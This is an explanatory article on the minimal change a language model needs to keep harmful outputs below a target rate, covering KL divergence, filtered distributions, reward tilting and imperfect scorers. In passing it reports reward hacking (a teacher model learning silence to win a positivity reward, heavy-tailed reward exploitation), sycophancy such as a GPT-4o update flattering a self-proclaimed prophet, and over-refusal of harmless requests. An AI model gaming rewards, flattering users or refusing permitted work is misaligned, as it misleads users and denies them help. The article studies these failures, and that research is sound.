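# How much a language model must change to keep rare harmful outputs below a target rate

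## What does it mean to keep harmful outputs below a target rate?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, responds to a prompt, such as a user's question, by continuing the text. The text it learns from includes insults, fraud and dangerous instructions, so developers train it further to make harmful responses rare. This training seldom makes them impossible, so a realistic goal is to keep them below a target rate, such as one in ten thousand responses or one in a million. Lowering the rate means changing the model, and many people suspect that the change also makes the model's confidence less reliable and its answers more uniform and more flattering. Whether it does depends partly on how large the change has to be.

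### A model as a probability distribution

The pieces of a response are tokens: words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

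$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

If a model has a 0.3 probability of starting its response to a prompt with "The", and then a 0.5 probability of continuing with "capital", about 15% of its responses to that prompt begin "The capital". The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. The usual formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so a harmful response keeps some probability, however small, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before choosing one at random.

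A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, the developer collects prompts with good responses, including refusals of dangerous requests, and trains the model to assign a higher probability to each token of those responses. The basic method doesn't limit how much this training changes the model.

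Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures the change in each response's probability against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

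In reinforcement learning the model generates its own responses, a reward model (a second model that scores outputs) grades them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. The reward model only approximates what people want. Push too hard against it, warns Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the result can be long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from the reference model. Training then maximises

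$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Dorman and colleagues point out that DPO shares this kind of objective with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the variety in which the reward model learns from people's preferences.

The reference model need not be the base model. If a developer fine-tunes a model and then applies reinforcement learning, the reference for the reinforcement learning is normally the fine-tuned model. A measurement of how far reinforcement learning moved the model therefore excludes the changes made by fine-tuning.

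### Whose rate, over which prompts?

In practice, a judge decides which responses count as harmful. The judge may be a person, but is more often a classifier or another language model, and it labels each response to a prompt as harmful or not. The harmful set is everything the judge labels harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the harmful set would have been at least as large, and the same models might have had higher measured rates of harmful outputs. Judges also make mistakes, so a measured rate depends on both the model and the judge.

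For a single prompt, the rate is the probability that a response drawn from the model falls in the harmful set. This is an average over samples, so one sample gives very little information about it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to several safety-trained models. When they always took the most likely token at each step, which gives one fixed response per request, Llama-3.1-8B (a small model from Meta) responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request from the same model, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests, because the random draws included unlikely responses that the single fixed response could not show.

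A rate for the model as a whole then averages over prompts as well:

$$\text{rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\pi(\text{harmful} \mid x)\,\right],$$

where $D$ is some distribution of prompts. The choice of $D$ can swamp everything else. Suppose that one message in ten thousand asks for something dangerous, and that the model complies with one in a hundred of those and never misbehaves otherwise. Its rate over all traffic is one in a million; its rate over dangerous requests is one in a hundred. Both figures are correct. Safety benchmarks tend to consist of dangerous requests, while real traffic is mostly mundane: Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. A benchmark rate and a traffic rate are thus not comparable without a good deal of extra information.

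An average rate can also hide prompts that are much more likely to produce harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully about five times in a trillion. For the worst rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand. The first estimate is too small for its exact value to be reliable, but the two differ by a factor of hundreds of millions, and a user could choose the worse wording by accident.

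The starting rate, $p$, is the probability of a harmful output under the reference model, and the target rate, $q$, is the level that training must bring it below. The comparison makes sense only if prompts, judge and sampling settings stay the same. The reduction factor, $R$, says how many times smaller the odds of a harmful output must become:

$$R = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

Reducing the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million gives $R \approx 1001$, almost the same as $p/q = 1000$. Whether we use odds or probabilities matters only when harmful outputs are common to begin with. For example, going from one in two to one in a thousand reduces the probability by a factor of 500 but the odds by a factor of 999.

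### Why one in a million is not small

A service that gives a billion responses a day, one in a million of them harmful, gives a thousand harmful responses a day. A billion is, if anything, low for the largest services. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University, reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's products had passed one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the company's post *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), and in early November its head of consumer products, Adam Fry, put ChatGPT alone at 1.2 billion (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026).

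If each weekly user still sends as many messages as in 2025, users now send a little over four billion a day. A harmful-output rate of one in a million would then mean more than four thousand harmful responses a day, and a developer who wanted fewer than one a day on average would need a rate below one in four billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion as an example of the range that matters. Measuring rates that low by drawing samples and counting the harmful ones takes too many samples to be practical.

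A harmful output is a response that a judge would flag, and many such responses injure nobody. As Lambert notes, modern chat products run separate filters over prompts and responses, so users may see fewer harmful outputs than the model generates. The rates $p$ and $q$ are for the model alone, without filters.

### How far a model has moved

Distortion means the distance between the changed model's output distribution and the reference model's. (Voting theory uses the word for something unrelated.) The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

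$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we draw responses from the new model, find how many times likelier each one has become, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The unit is the nat, and a response that has become $e$ (about 2.72) times likelier counts as one nat in the average.

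Total variation distance is easier to picture. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of responses. It ranges from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never give the same response, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit.

If training moves a model from a 50/50 split between two answers to a 90/10 split, the KL divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, which is 0.368 nats. The total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, is 0.4, because the favoured answer's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

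Swapping the two models in the KL formula changes the result to 0.511 nats. The order matters a great deal for harmful outputs, because if the new model reduces a response's probability to zero, KL(reference, new) is infinite, while KL(new, reference), which the penalty in reinforcement learning uses, stays finite.

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the probability ratio is a sum over tokens. An average shift of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens comes to 5 nats for the whole response. Per-token and per-response figures for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred.

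### The feared side effects

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence may be stated ("I am 90% sure") or implied by the probability the model gives its answer. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and gets seventy right, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points.

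Output diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ in wording or meaning. To measure differences in meaning, researchers often sample a batch of answers and convert each into a list of numbers, using a model built to give similar texts similar numbers. They then compute the average distance between pairs, which is close to zero for a batch of near-identical poems.

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or praising them against the evidence. It, too, is usually measured with a judge. Angell and colleagues used 20 harmless but leading questions and had a language model score each response from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence. They counted a response as sycophantic if it scored at least 50 on both. This is the same set-up as for harmful outputs, with a different judge, so one could treat sycophantic responses as a separate harmful set with its own target rate. The suspicion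 about side effects concerns a different case, in which a developer tries to reduce other harms and gets more sycophancy as a by-product.

### Two claims, often run together

The hypothesis that a low harm rate spoils a model in these ways combines two claims, either of which could be true even if the other is false. The first is that a low target rate requires a large distortion of the model. The second is that a large distortion makes the model's confidence less reliable, its answers more alike and its flattery more frequent.

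A model that responds harmfully once in a thousand times has only a thousandth of its probability on harmful outputs. Even if large shifts always do damage, training could avoid that damage if it could move that thousandth and leave the rest alone. Whether it can depends largely on how well it distinguishes harmful outputs from similar harmless ones.

Even if low targets do force large shifts, the size of a shift alone does not determine how it affects the model's answers. Suppose a reference model opens one response in a thousand with the word "Certainly", and a trained model opens every response with it but otherwise continues exactly as the reference model would. The KL divergence is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, and the total variation distance is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1. Yet if the opening word has no bearing on what follows, the answers are as accurate and as varied as before. A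 small average shift can also hide a large change on a few prompts. If one prompt in a thousand invites flattery and the model begins to flatter on every one of them, the average total variation distance may be no more than 0.001.

A side effect can be attributed to the low target rate itself only if it persists when the developer keeps the target and changes the data, the reward and the method. Seeing a model become safer and more sycophantic in the same round of training doesn't establish this. Lambert traces sycophancy partly to preference data that give too much weight to being supportive, and cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Such data would encourage flattery whatever the target rate for other harms. The same difficulty arises with over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because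 it resembles a harmful one. Around the time of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, chat models were refusing to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, and points to the developers' guidelines for their data and the balance they chose between safety and other abilities.

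## How small can the change be if every harmful output is recognised?

Suppose that the judge never makes a mistake and that training can give the model any output distribution. Real training satisfies neither condition, but under both there is an exact formula for the smallest change that meets a target rate. That change is tiny for a model that rarely produces harmful outputs.

### The least possible change

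Take a single prompt with starting rate $p$ and a lower target rate $q$. A new model that meets the target gives less probability to harmful outputs as a group. It may also reshuffle probability within the harmful group, or within the harmless one. KL divergence splits into exactly these parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{shift between the groups}} + \; q\,K_{\text{harmful}} + (1-q)\,K_{\text{harmless}}.$$

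$K_{\text{harmful}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over harmful outputs alone, and $K_{\text{harmless}}$ is the same for harmless outputs. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the new model keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The term for the shift between the groups is therefore the smallest KL divergence that can meet the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, obtains the same formula for models that learn from an automatic checker of right and wrong answers, with right answers in place of harmless outputs.

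As $q$ falls towards zero, the formula approaches $-\ln(1-p)$, which is very close to $p$ when $p$ is small. Measured by total variation distance, the change is $p - q$, the drop in the probability of the harmful group.

| Starting rate | Least KL for a target of one in a million | Limit as the target goes to zero | Total variation distance at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00099 nats | 0.00100 nats | 0.001 |
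| 1% | 0.0100 nats | 0.0101 nats | 0.01 |
| 90% | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats | 0.90 |

Moving from a 50/50 split to 90/10 is a change of 0.368 nats, about 370 times the change in the top row. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe KL divergence as the evidence we should expect to gather, by watching the new model, that we are watching the new model and not the old one. If the old model was harmful once in a thousand responses and the new one never is, it takes about a thousand responses to raise the odds that we are watching the new model by a factor of $e$.

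The target hardly affects how much the model must change. If the harmful rate starts at 0.1%, cutting it to one in a million takes 99% of the change needed to cut it to zero, and going the rest of the way adds less than 0.00001 nats. By this calculation, a developer who can accept the change needed for a target of one in a million can also accept the change needed for one in a trillion.

The starting rate matters much more. If the model complies with a prompt 90% of the time, removing the harmful outputs requires a change of 2.30 nats, because the model now has to do something else nine times out of ten. Suppose 1% of prompts are like this and the model never misbehaves on the rest. The overall starting rate is then 0.9%, and the average change is about 0.023 nats per prompt. If every prompt had a starting rate of 0.9% instead, the average change would be only 0.009 nats. Concentrating the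 harm therefore makes the required change about two and a half times larger in this example, but the average is still small, and the model changes only on the prompts where the developer wanted it to.

### The filtered distribution

At a target of exactly zero, only one distribution achieves the minimum. It is the filtered distribution: the reference distribution with harmful outputs removed and all others scaled up equally,

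$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/(1-p) & \text{if } y \text{ is harmless,} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful.} \end{cases}$$

With a starting rate of $p = 0.1\%$, filtering out the harmful outputs makes every harmless output 1.001 times as likely. The logarithm of that factor is the same for every output the filtered model can give, so its average, the KL divergence from the reference model, is exactly $-\ln(1-p)$. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that any other model with no harmful outputs is further from the reference model, by an amount equal to its KL divergence from the filtered model.

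Equal scaling does not change the relative probabilities of harmless outputs. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa" as the place. If both sentences are acceptable, the ratio is still 100 after filtering. Filtering therefore preserves the model's knowledge, along with its errors in the same proportion.

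Filtering therefore doesn't reduce the variety among harmless outputs, though it can make the responses to a single prompt more alike overall. If 90% of the responses to a request are harmful and the other 10% are refusals, the filtered model always refuses. Filtering has removed the variety among the harmful answers, but the refusals still differ from one another as much as before.

When the target is above zero, the method is nearly the same. The closest model multiplies the probability of every harmful output by $q/p$ and that of every harmless output by $(1-q)/(1-p)$.

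### What a fixed charge on harmful outputs does

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at this same family of distributions. For any candidate model $\pi$, the training objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{tilt}}), \qquad \pi_{\text{tilt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

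where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the last KL divergence is zero, which means that the best possible model is $\pi_{\text{tilt}}$. This is the exponential tilt: each output's probability, reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by the KL coefficient.

Now let the reward be $-c$ for every harmful output and 0 for every harmless one. All harmful outputs shrink by the same factor relative to the harmless ones, and the odds of a harmful output fall by

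$$R = e^{c/\beta}.$$

Cutting harmful outputs a thousandfold requires a penalty of $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ times the KL coefficient $\beta$, or 0.69 when $\beta = 0.1$. Each further tenfold cut requires another 2.30 times $\beta$. The penalty must grow without limit as the target rate approaches zero, but the KL divergence never exceeds $-\ln(1-p)$. A large penalty therefore does not by itself mean a large change to the model.

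Any finite penalty on harmful outputs leaves them with some probability. Dymetman shows that the total variation distance between the tilted and filtered distributions equals the remaining harmful rate, so the two distributions converge as the penalty rises or $\beta$ falls.

A fixed penalty divides the odds of a harmful output by the same factor on every prompt, so the final rate depends on the starting rate. A penalty of 6.91 times $\beta$ lowers a prompt's rate of harmful outputs from 0.1% to one in a million, but it lowers a rate of 90% only to about 0.9%. Lowering the 90% rate to one in a million takes a penalty of about 16 times $\beta$. Dymetman therefore thinks that developers should specify the rate they want instead of picking $\beta$ directly. He suggests estimating the starting rate from a batch of samples and using it to work out the right $\beta$, which is easy when the starting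 rate is 10% but much harder when it is one in a million.

### Why the order of the two models matters

All the values above are for KL(new, reference), the direction that training penalises. The opposite direction, KL(reference, new), measures how badly the new model predicts the reference model's outputs. When the rate is cut from 0.1% to one in a million, KL(reference, new) is 0.0059 nats, about six times as large as KL(new, reference). That is still small, but it grows without limit as the target rate falls. Each further tenfold cut adds about 0.0023 nats, because the reference model still gives a harmful output once in a thousand responses and the new model assigns each of these a tenth of the probability it did before.

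KL(reference, new) is not very useful as a measure of damage when the target is zero, because it is infinite even if only one response in a thousand is removed. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) therefore uses KL(new, reference) to define the smallest update that removes unwanted outputs, and arrives at the same filtered distribution.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters when a developer trains a model directly towards the filtered distribution. KL(new, filtered) is infinite for any model that gives harmful outputs any probability, so it can't guide the training of an ordinary language model. The developer can use KL(filtered, new) instead, because it is finite.

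### Rare outputs do not stay rare by themselves

The same arithmetic has an uncomfortable side. Raising an output from one in a billion to 1% costs

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1 - 10^{-9}} = 0.151 \text{ nats},$$

less than half the price of moving from a 50/50 split to 90/10. The output has become ten million times likelier. But KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that factor, about 16, and then weights it by the output's new probability of 1%.

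A KL penalty alone does not keep rare outputs rare. Under the exponential tilt, if the reward model mistakenly gives an output a bonus of about 16 times $\beta$, that is enough to raise its probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The user's protection in such a case depends mainly on the accuracy of the reward, and the penalty adds fairly little.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high scores are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can have an average reward as high as you like under any limit on KL, however small. The construction takes the outputs whose reward is above a very large threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to about $c/t$. This adds about $c$ to the average reward, while the KL shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If the high scores come from errors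 in the reward model, the outputs need be no better than before. This can't happen with light-tailed rewards, because a limit on KL then also limits the average reward.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They also searched for strings that the larger model would wrongly score highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have required a change of 13.35 nats and raised average reward by only 0.026. These results are reassuring about those two models, but both are small and old by now, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may behave differently.

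A reward with a fixed range also limits the problem. If it runs from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tilt can't raise the odds of any output, or cut the odds of harm, by more than a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to large probability ratios, and proves that under a broad condition on the tails, the reward then can't grow without limit on a fixed budget.

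Cohen and colleagues showed how far a model can drift under a KL limit that seems strict. They had the base model Mixtral-8x7B play both teacher and student in a written conversation, and trained the teacher with a reward for positive-sounding student replies. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which was good enough. The first few silent turns added a lot of divergence, but after that the base model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost none. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

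A divergence of ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference model shows it once in 22,000 conversations. It is also about ten thousand times the divergence needed to reduce the harmful rate for a single response from 0.1% to one in a million, and the penalty does not reserve the budget for that purpose. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not weaken the effect, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

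They also make a broader theoretical argument. Examples of people's behaviour don't fully determine what people would do in a new situation, so a model that imitates them has to leave some probability for things they would never do. Reinforcement learning can then find and amplify those behaviours, especially simple ones. The proof concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build, and the silent teacher supports only parts of the argument.

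Limiting total variation distance would protect less well against rare harmful outputs than limiting KL divergence. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1% produces a total variation distance of about 0.01, and so does raising it from 1% to 2%, but the first increase produces nearly forty times as much KL divergence as the second. A finite KL divergence also guarantees that any output with a probability of exactly zero under the reference model still has zero probability under the new one, although language models almost never give an output a probability of exactly zero.

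### Can a language model reach the ideal?

The filtered distribution is easy to define, but a language model has to generate it one token at a time. Kim and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if P differs from NP. That P differs from NP is a widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

The proof uses a model that writes out a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution. The judge accepts the text only if the solution is correct, which is quick to check. The filtered distribution therefore contains only puzzles that have a solution. If an efficient token-by-token model could represent this distribution, we could give that model any puzzle and look at the probability it assigns. The probability would be positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This would give us a fast way to decide whether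 a puzzle has a solution, which is impossible if P differs from NP.

The theorem rules out an exact match for some combinations of model and judge. It doesn't give the size of the gap or establish that a judge of harmful text is among the hard cases. But Kim and colleagues point out that even banning a single word is awkward. Software can block the word "malaria" whenever it is about to appear, but the model will still write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" as often as before and then have to finish the sentence some other way. In the filtered distribution, that opening would be rarer. To match it, the model must estimate at every token how likely the rest of the text is to contain the banned word.

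Fine-tuning on acceptable examples never reduces the rate of harmful outputs to exactly zero, because every token keeps a positive probability. The same is true of reinforcement learning and DPO. This doesn't rule out meeting a target of one in a million, since a positive probability can be arbitrarily small.

Pushing a model hard towards a distribution that it can't represent may itself distort the model's outputs. Dymetman demonstrated this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. About 35% of the reference model's outputs were valid. The trained model chose each token using only the previous one, so its choice of the last token couldn't depend directly on the first. As $\beta$ fell, validity rose to nearly 100%, but the model achieved this by writing the same token three times. At $\beta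 = 0.1$, it gave 97% of its probability to one of the nine sequences that the filtered distribution covers. Another model with the same restriction came much closer to the filtered distribution, but only 39% of its outputs were valid. Near-perfect compliance therefore required a large distortion in this toy, because the model was too simple to comply in any other way. It is unclear how much of this applies to a large language model that starts at 99.9% compliance. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write mathematical proofs, attribute such losses of variety to the way training approaches the filtered distribution, not to the distribution itself.

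Kim and colleagues propose rejection sampling as the repair, which means drawing outputs until one passes a check. Applied to the reference model, this gives exactly the filtered distribution without any training. If a fraction $p$ of outputs is harmful, the average number of draws is $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.001 for a harmful rate of 0.1% and ten for a prompt with a rate of 90%. When harms are rare and the judge is perfect, rejection sampling therefore adds almost no computation apart from running the judge. Systems with output filters already do something similar.

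When acceptable outputs are rare, drawing from the reference model takes too long. The method of Kim and colleagues, which they call GUARD, first trains a model to approximate the filtered distribution and then applies rejection sampling to that model. The two steps obey a neat identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filtered}}, \pi_{\text{trained}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filtered}}, \pi_{\text{output}}) - \ln(\text{acceptance rate}),$$

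where $\pi_{\text{output}}$ is the distribution of the outputs that pass. The error in training thus divides into a distortion that rejection can't remove and a cost in wasted draws. Reducing the left-hand side puts a tighter limit on both.

Kim and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, had to write 30 tokens of text that included the word "amazing". Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023, or about one in 435 attempts, to 0.416, and the accepted texts lay 0.633 nats from the filtered distribution. A crude alternative, which forced "amazing" in as the last token if it hadn't yet appeared, was 6.06 nats away. In the second task, a version of GPT-2 had to continue a story with a sad opening and give it a very happy ending. Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306.

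They also tried asking for the word "amazing" or the happy ending in the prompt, then applying the same rejection step. Every accepted output met the requirement under both methods, but the prompted ones were more alike. The average similarity in meaning between pairs of "amazing" texts was 0.365 under the filtered distribution, 0.372 with the trained model and 0.488 with prompting, where higher means more similar. For the stories, the figures were 0.876, 0.868 and 0.956. The trained model's accepted outputs kept nearly all the variety that filtering leaves, so the loss of variety with prompting came from the prompting rather than from perfect compliance.

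Neither task involved harmful text, and both required a much larger change to the model than removing a rare harm does. Keeping only outputs that contain "amazing" changes the reference model by 6.1 nats, while removing harmful outputs that occur at a rate of 0.1% changes it by 0.001 nats. The tasks were easier in one respect, because a program can check for a word without error. GUARD guarantees only that outputs pass the judge, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that harmful outputs the judge misses will also pass.

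## How does the cost grow when harmful outputs are hard to recognise?

In practice, a developer has only a score, from a classifier or a reward model, that tends to be higher for harmful outputs than for harmless ones. Because their scores overlap, removing the harmful outputs also removes some harmless ones. This can require a far larger change to the model than the tiny one that would be enough if the developer could recognise harmful outputs perfectly.

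### The rule for a filter

Suppose a filter passes a share $a$ of harmless outputs and a share $b$ of harmful ones, and the model keeps drawing until something passes. The odds of a harmful output become

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{a}{b}.$$

To cut the odds of a harmful output $R$-fold, the filter must pass harmful outputs at $1/R$ of the rate at which it passes harmless ones. For a thousandfold cut, a filter that passes every harmless output can pass one harmful output in a thousand. If it passes only half of the harmless outputs, it can pass only one harmful output in two thousand.

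As with perfect filtering, the KL divergence from the reference model is minus the logarithm of the share of all outputs kept. When harmful outputs are rare, this is very close to $-\ln a$, where $a$ is the share of harmless outputs kept. The divergence is 0.01 nats if the filter keeps 99% of harmless outputs, 0.69 if it keeps half and 4.6 if it keeps 1%. Even 0.01 nats is ten times the divergence needed to remove all harmful outputs with a perfect filter when they make up 0.1% of the total.

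Training reweights outputs instead of rejecting them, but the same condition on $R$ applies. The average weight on harmful outputs must be $1/R$ of the average weight on harmless ones.

### A worked example with overlapping scores

Purely as an illustration, suppose the scores of harmless outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of harmful outputs a normal distribution with mean $d$, both with variance 1. A larger $d$ makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Harmful outputs are rare, and the aim is $R = 1000$.

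One approach is a linear tilt, which is what a KL penalty produces if the reward falls steadily as the score rises. It multiplies the probability of an output with score $s$ by $e^{-\lambda s}$. The average weight is $e^{\lambda^2/2}$ for harmless outputs and $e^{\lambda^2/2 - \lambda d}$ for harmful ones, so $R = e^{\lambda d}$ and $\lambda = \ln R / d$. The tilt moves the average harmless score from 0 to $-\lambda$, which costs

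$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2} = \frac{(\ln R)^2}{2d^2} \text{ nats.}$$

A cut-off instead rejects every output above some score $t$ and leaves the rest alone. The $t$ that just meets the target satisfies $\Phi(t-d) = \Phi(t)/R$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The cost is then $-\ln \Phi(t)$.

| $d$ | How often the scorer ranks a harmful output above a harmless one | Linear tilt, $R = 1000$ | Harmless outputs kept by cut-off, $R = 1000$ | Cut-off, $R = 1000$ | Cut-off, $R$ = one million |
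|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 5.96 nats | 1.5% | 4.2 nats | 19 nats |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1.49 nats | 80% | 0.22 nats | 2.1 nats |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.66 nats | 99.8% | 0.002 nats | 0.12 nats |

The cut-off requires a smaller change to the model in every row, and at $d = 6$ the change is more than 300 times smaller. The linear tilt also shifts probability between outputs that are almost certainly harmless. At $d = 6$ it makes an output with a score of −1 ten times more likely relative to one with a score of +1. With a starting rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred million outputs scoring +1 are harmful, so there is no reason to favour the output scoring −1. The cut-off acts only where harmful outputs are relatively common. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule based on this score keeps more harmless outputs while passing the same share of harmful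 ones.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an exponential tilt is the best possible model under a KL penalty, because the tilt is best only for the reward it is given. If the reward keeps rising as the score falls, the tilt favours some outputs over others because of meaningless differences in score. If the reward were instead a fixed penalty multiplied by the probability of harm at each score, the tilt would be almost flat over the safe outputs and then drop steeply. This rounded cut-off would require a slightly smaller change to the model than a sharp one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a similar shape for a different reason. Very large rewards can lose their connection with real quality and destabilise training, so the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off.

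Improving the scorer also helps more than relaxing the target. In the table, the cut-off at $d = 6$ achieves a millionfold reduction with about half the change to the model that a thousandfold reduction requires at $d = 4$. With the linear tilt, the required change depends on the ratio of $\ln R$ to $d$, so doubling $d$ exactly offsets raising $R$ from a thousand to a million. The target matters a lot when the scorer is poor. At $d = 2$, a millionfold reduction would keep only about four of every billion harmless outputs, and a developer would do better to look for another scorer.

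### Blind spots

The example is optimistic because the tails of a normal curve shrink very fast. A real scorer may be completely unable to tell certain kinds of harmful output from harmless text.

Suppose 1% of harmful outputs receive exactly the same scores as harmless ones. A filter that keeps a share $a$ of harmless outputs also keeps a share $a$ of these harmful ones, so $b$ is at least $0.01a$ and $R$ can't exceed 100. If the starting rate is 0.1%, no threshold on that score can bring the rate much below 0.001%.

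A stricter threshold raises the cost but barely reduces the harmful rate further. If the good scorer from the table, with $d = 6$, has this blind spot, the threshold that keeps 99.8% of harmless outputs reduces the odds 91-fold instead of a thousandfold. Tightening it until only 10% of harmless outputs survive raises $R$ from 91 to 100, while the cost goes from 0.002 to 2.3 nats. If the disguised outputs tend to look even safer than ordinary harmless text, a stricter threshold can raise the harmful rate, because it removes a larger share of the harmless outputs than of the disguised ones.

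Adding a second scorer that misses different harmful outputs can lower the minimum achievable rate of harmful outputs. If each scorer completely misses 1% of harmful outputs, and the misses are independent, both will miss only one harmful output in ten thousand. But scorers trained on similar data are likely to share some of their mistakes.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make a filter very reliable in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce or worsen an injury to any person or animal. The researchers chose injuries arbitrarily, as a stand-in for catastrophic failures that non-experts could recognise.

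Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, on the stories and used it as the generator. A separate classifier, trained on about 166,000 contractor-labelled examples, estimated the probability that a sentence contained an injury. The system drew up to 100 sentences and used the first one that scored below a threshold. They chose the strictest threshold they found that had almost no effect on quality, which was an estimated injury probability of about 0.2%. The system rejected anything above that, including a great deal of harmless text.

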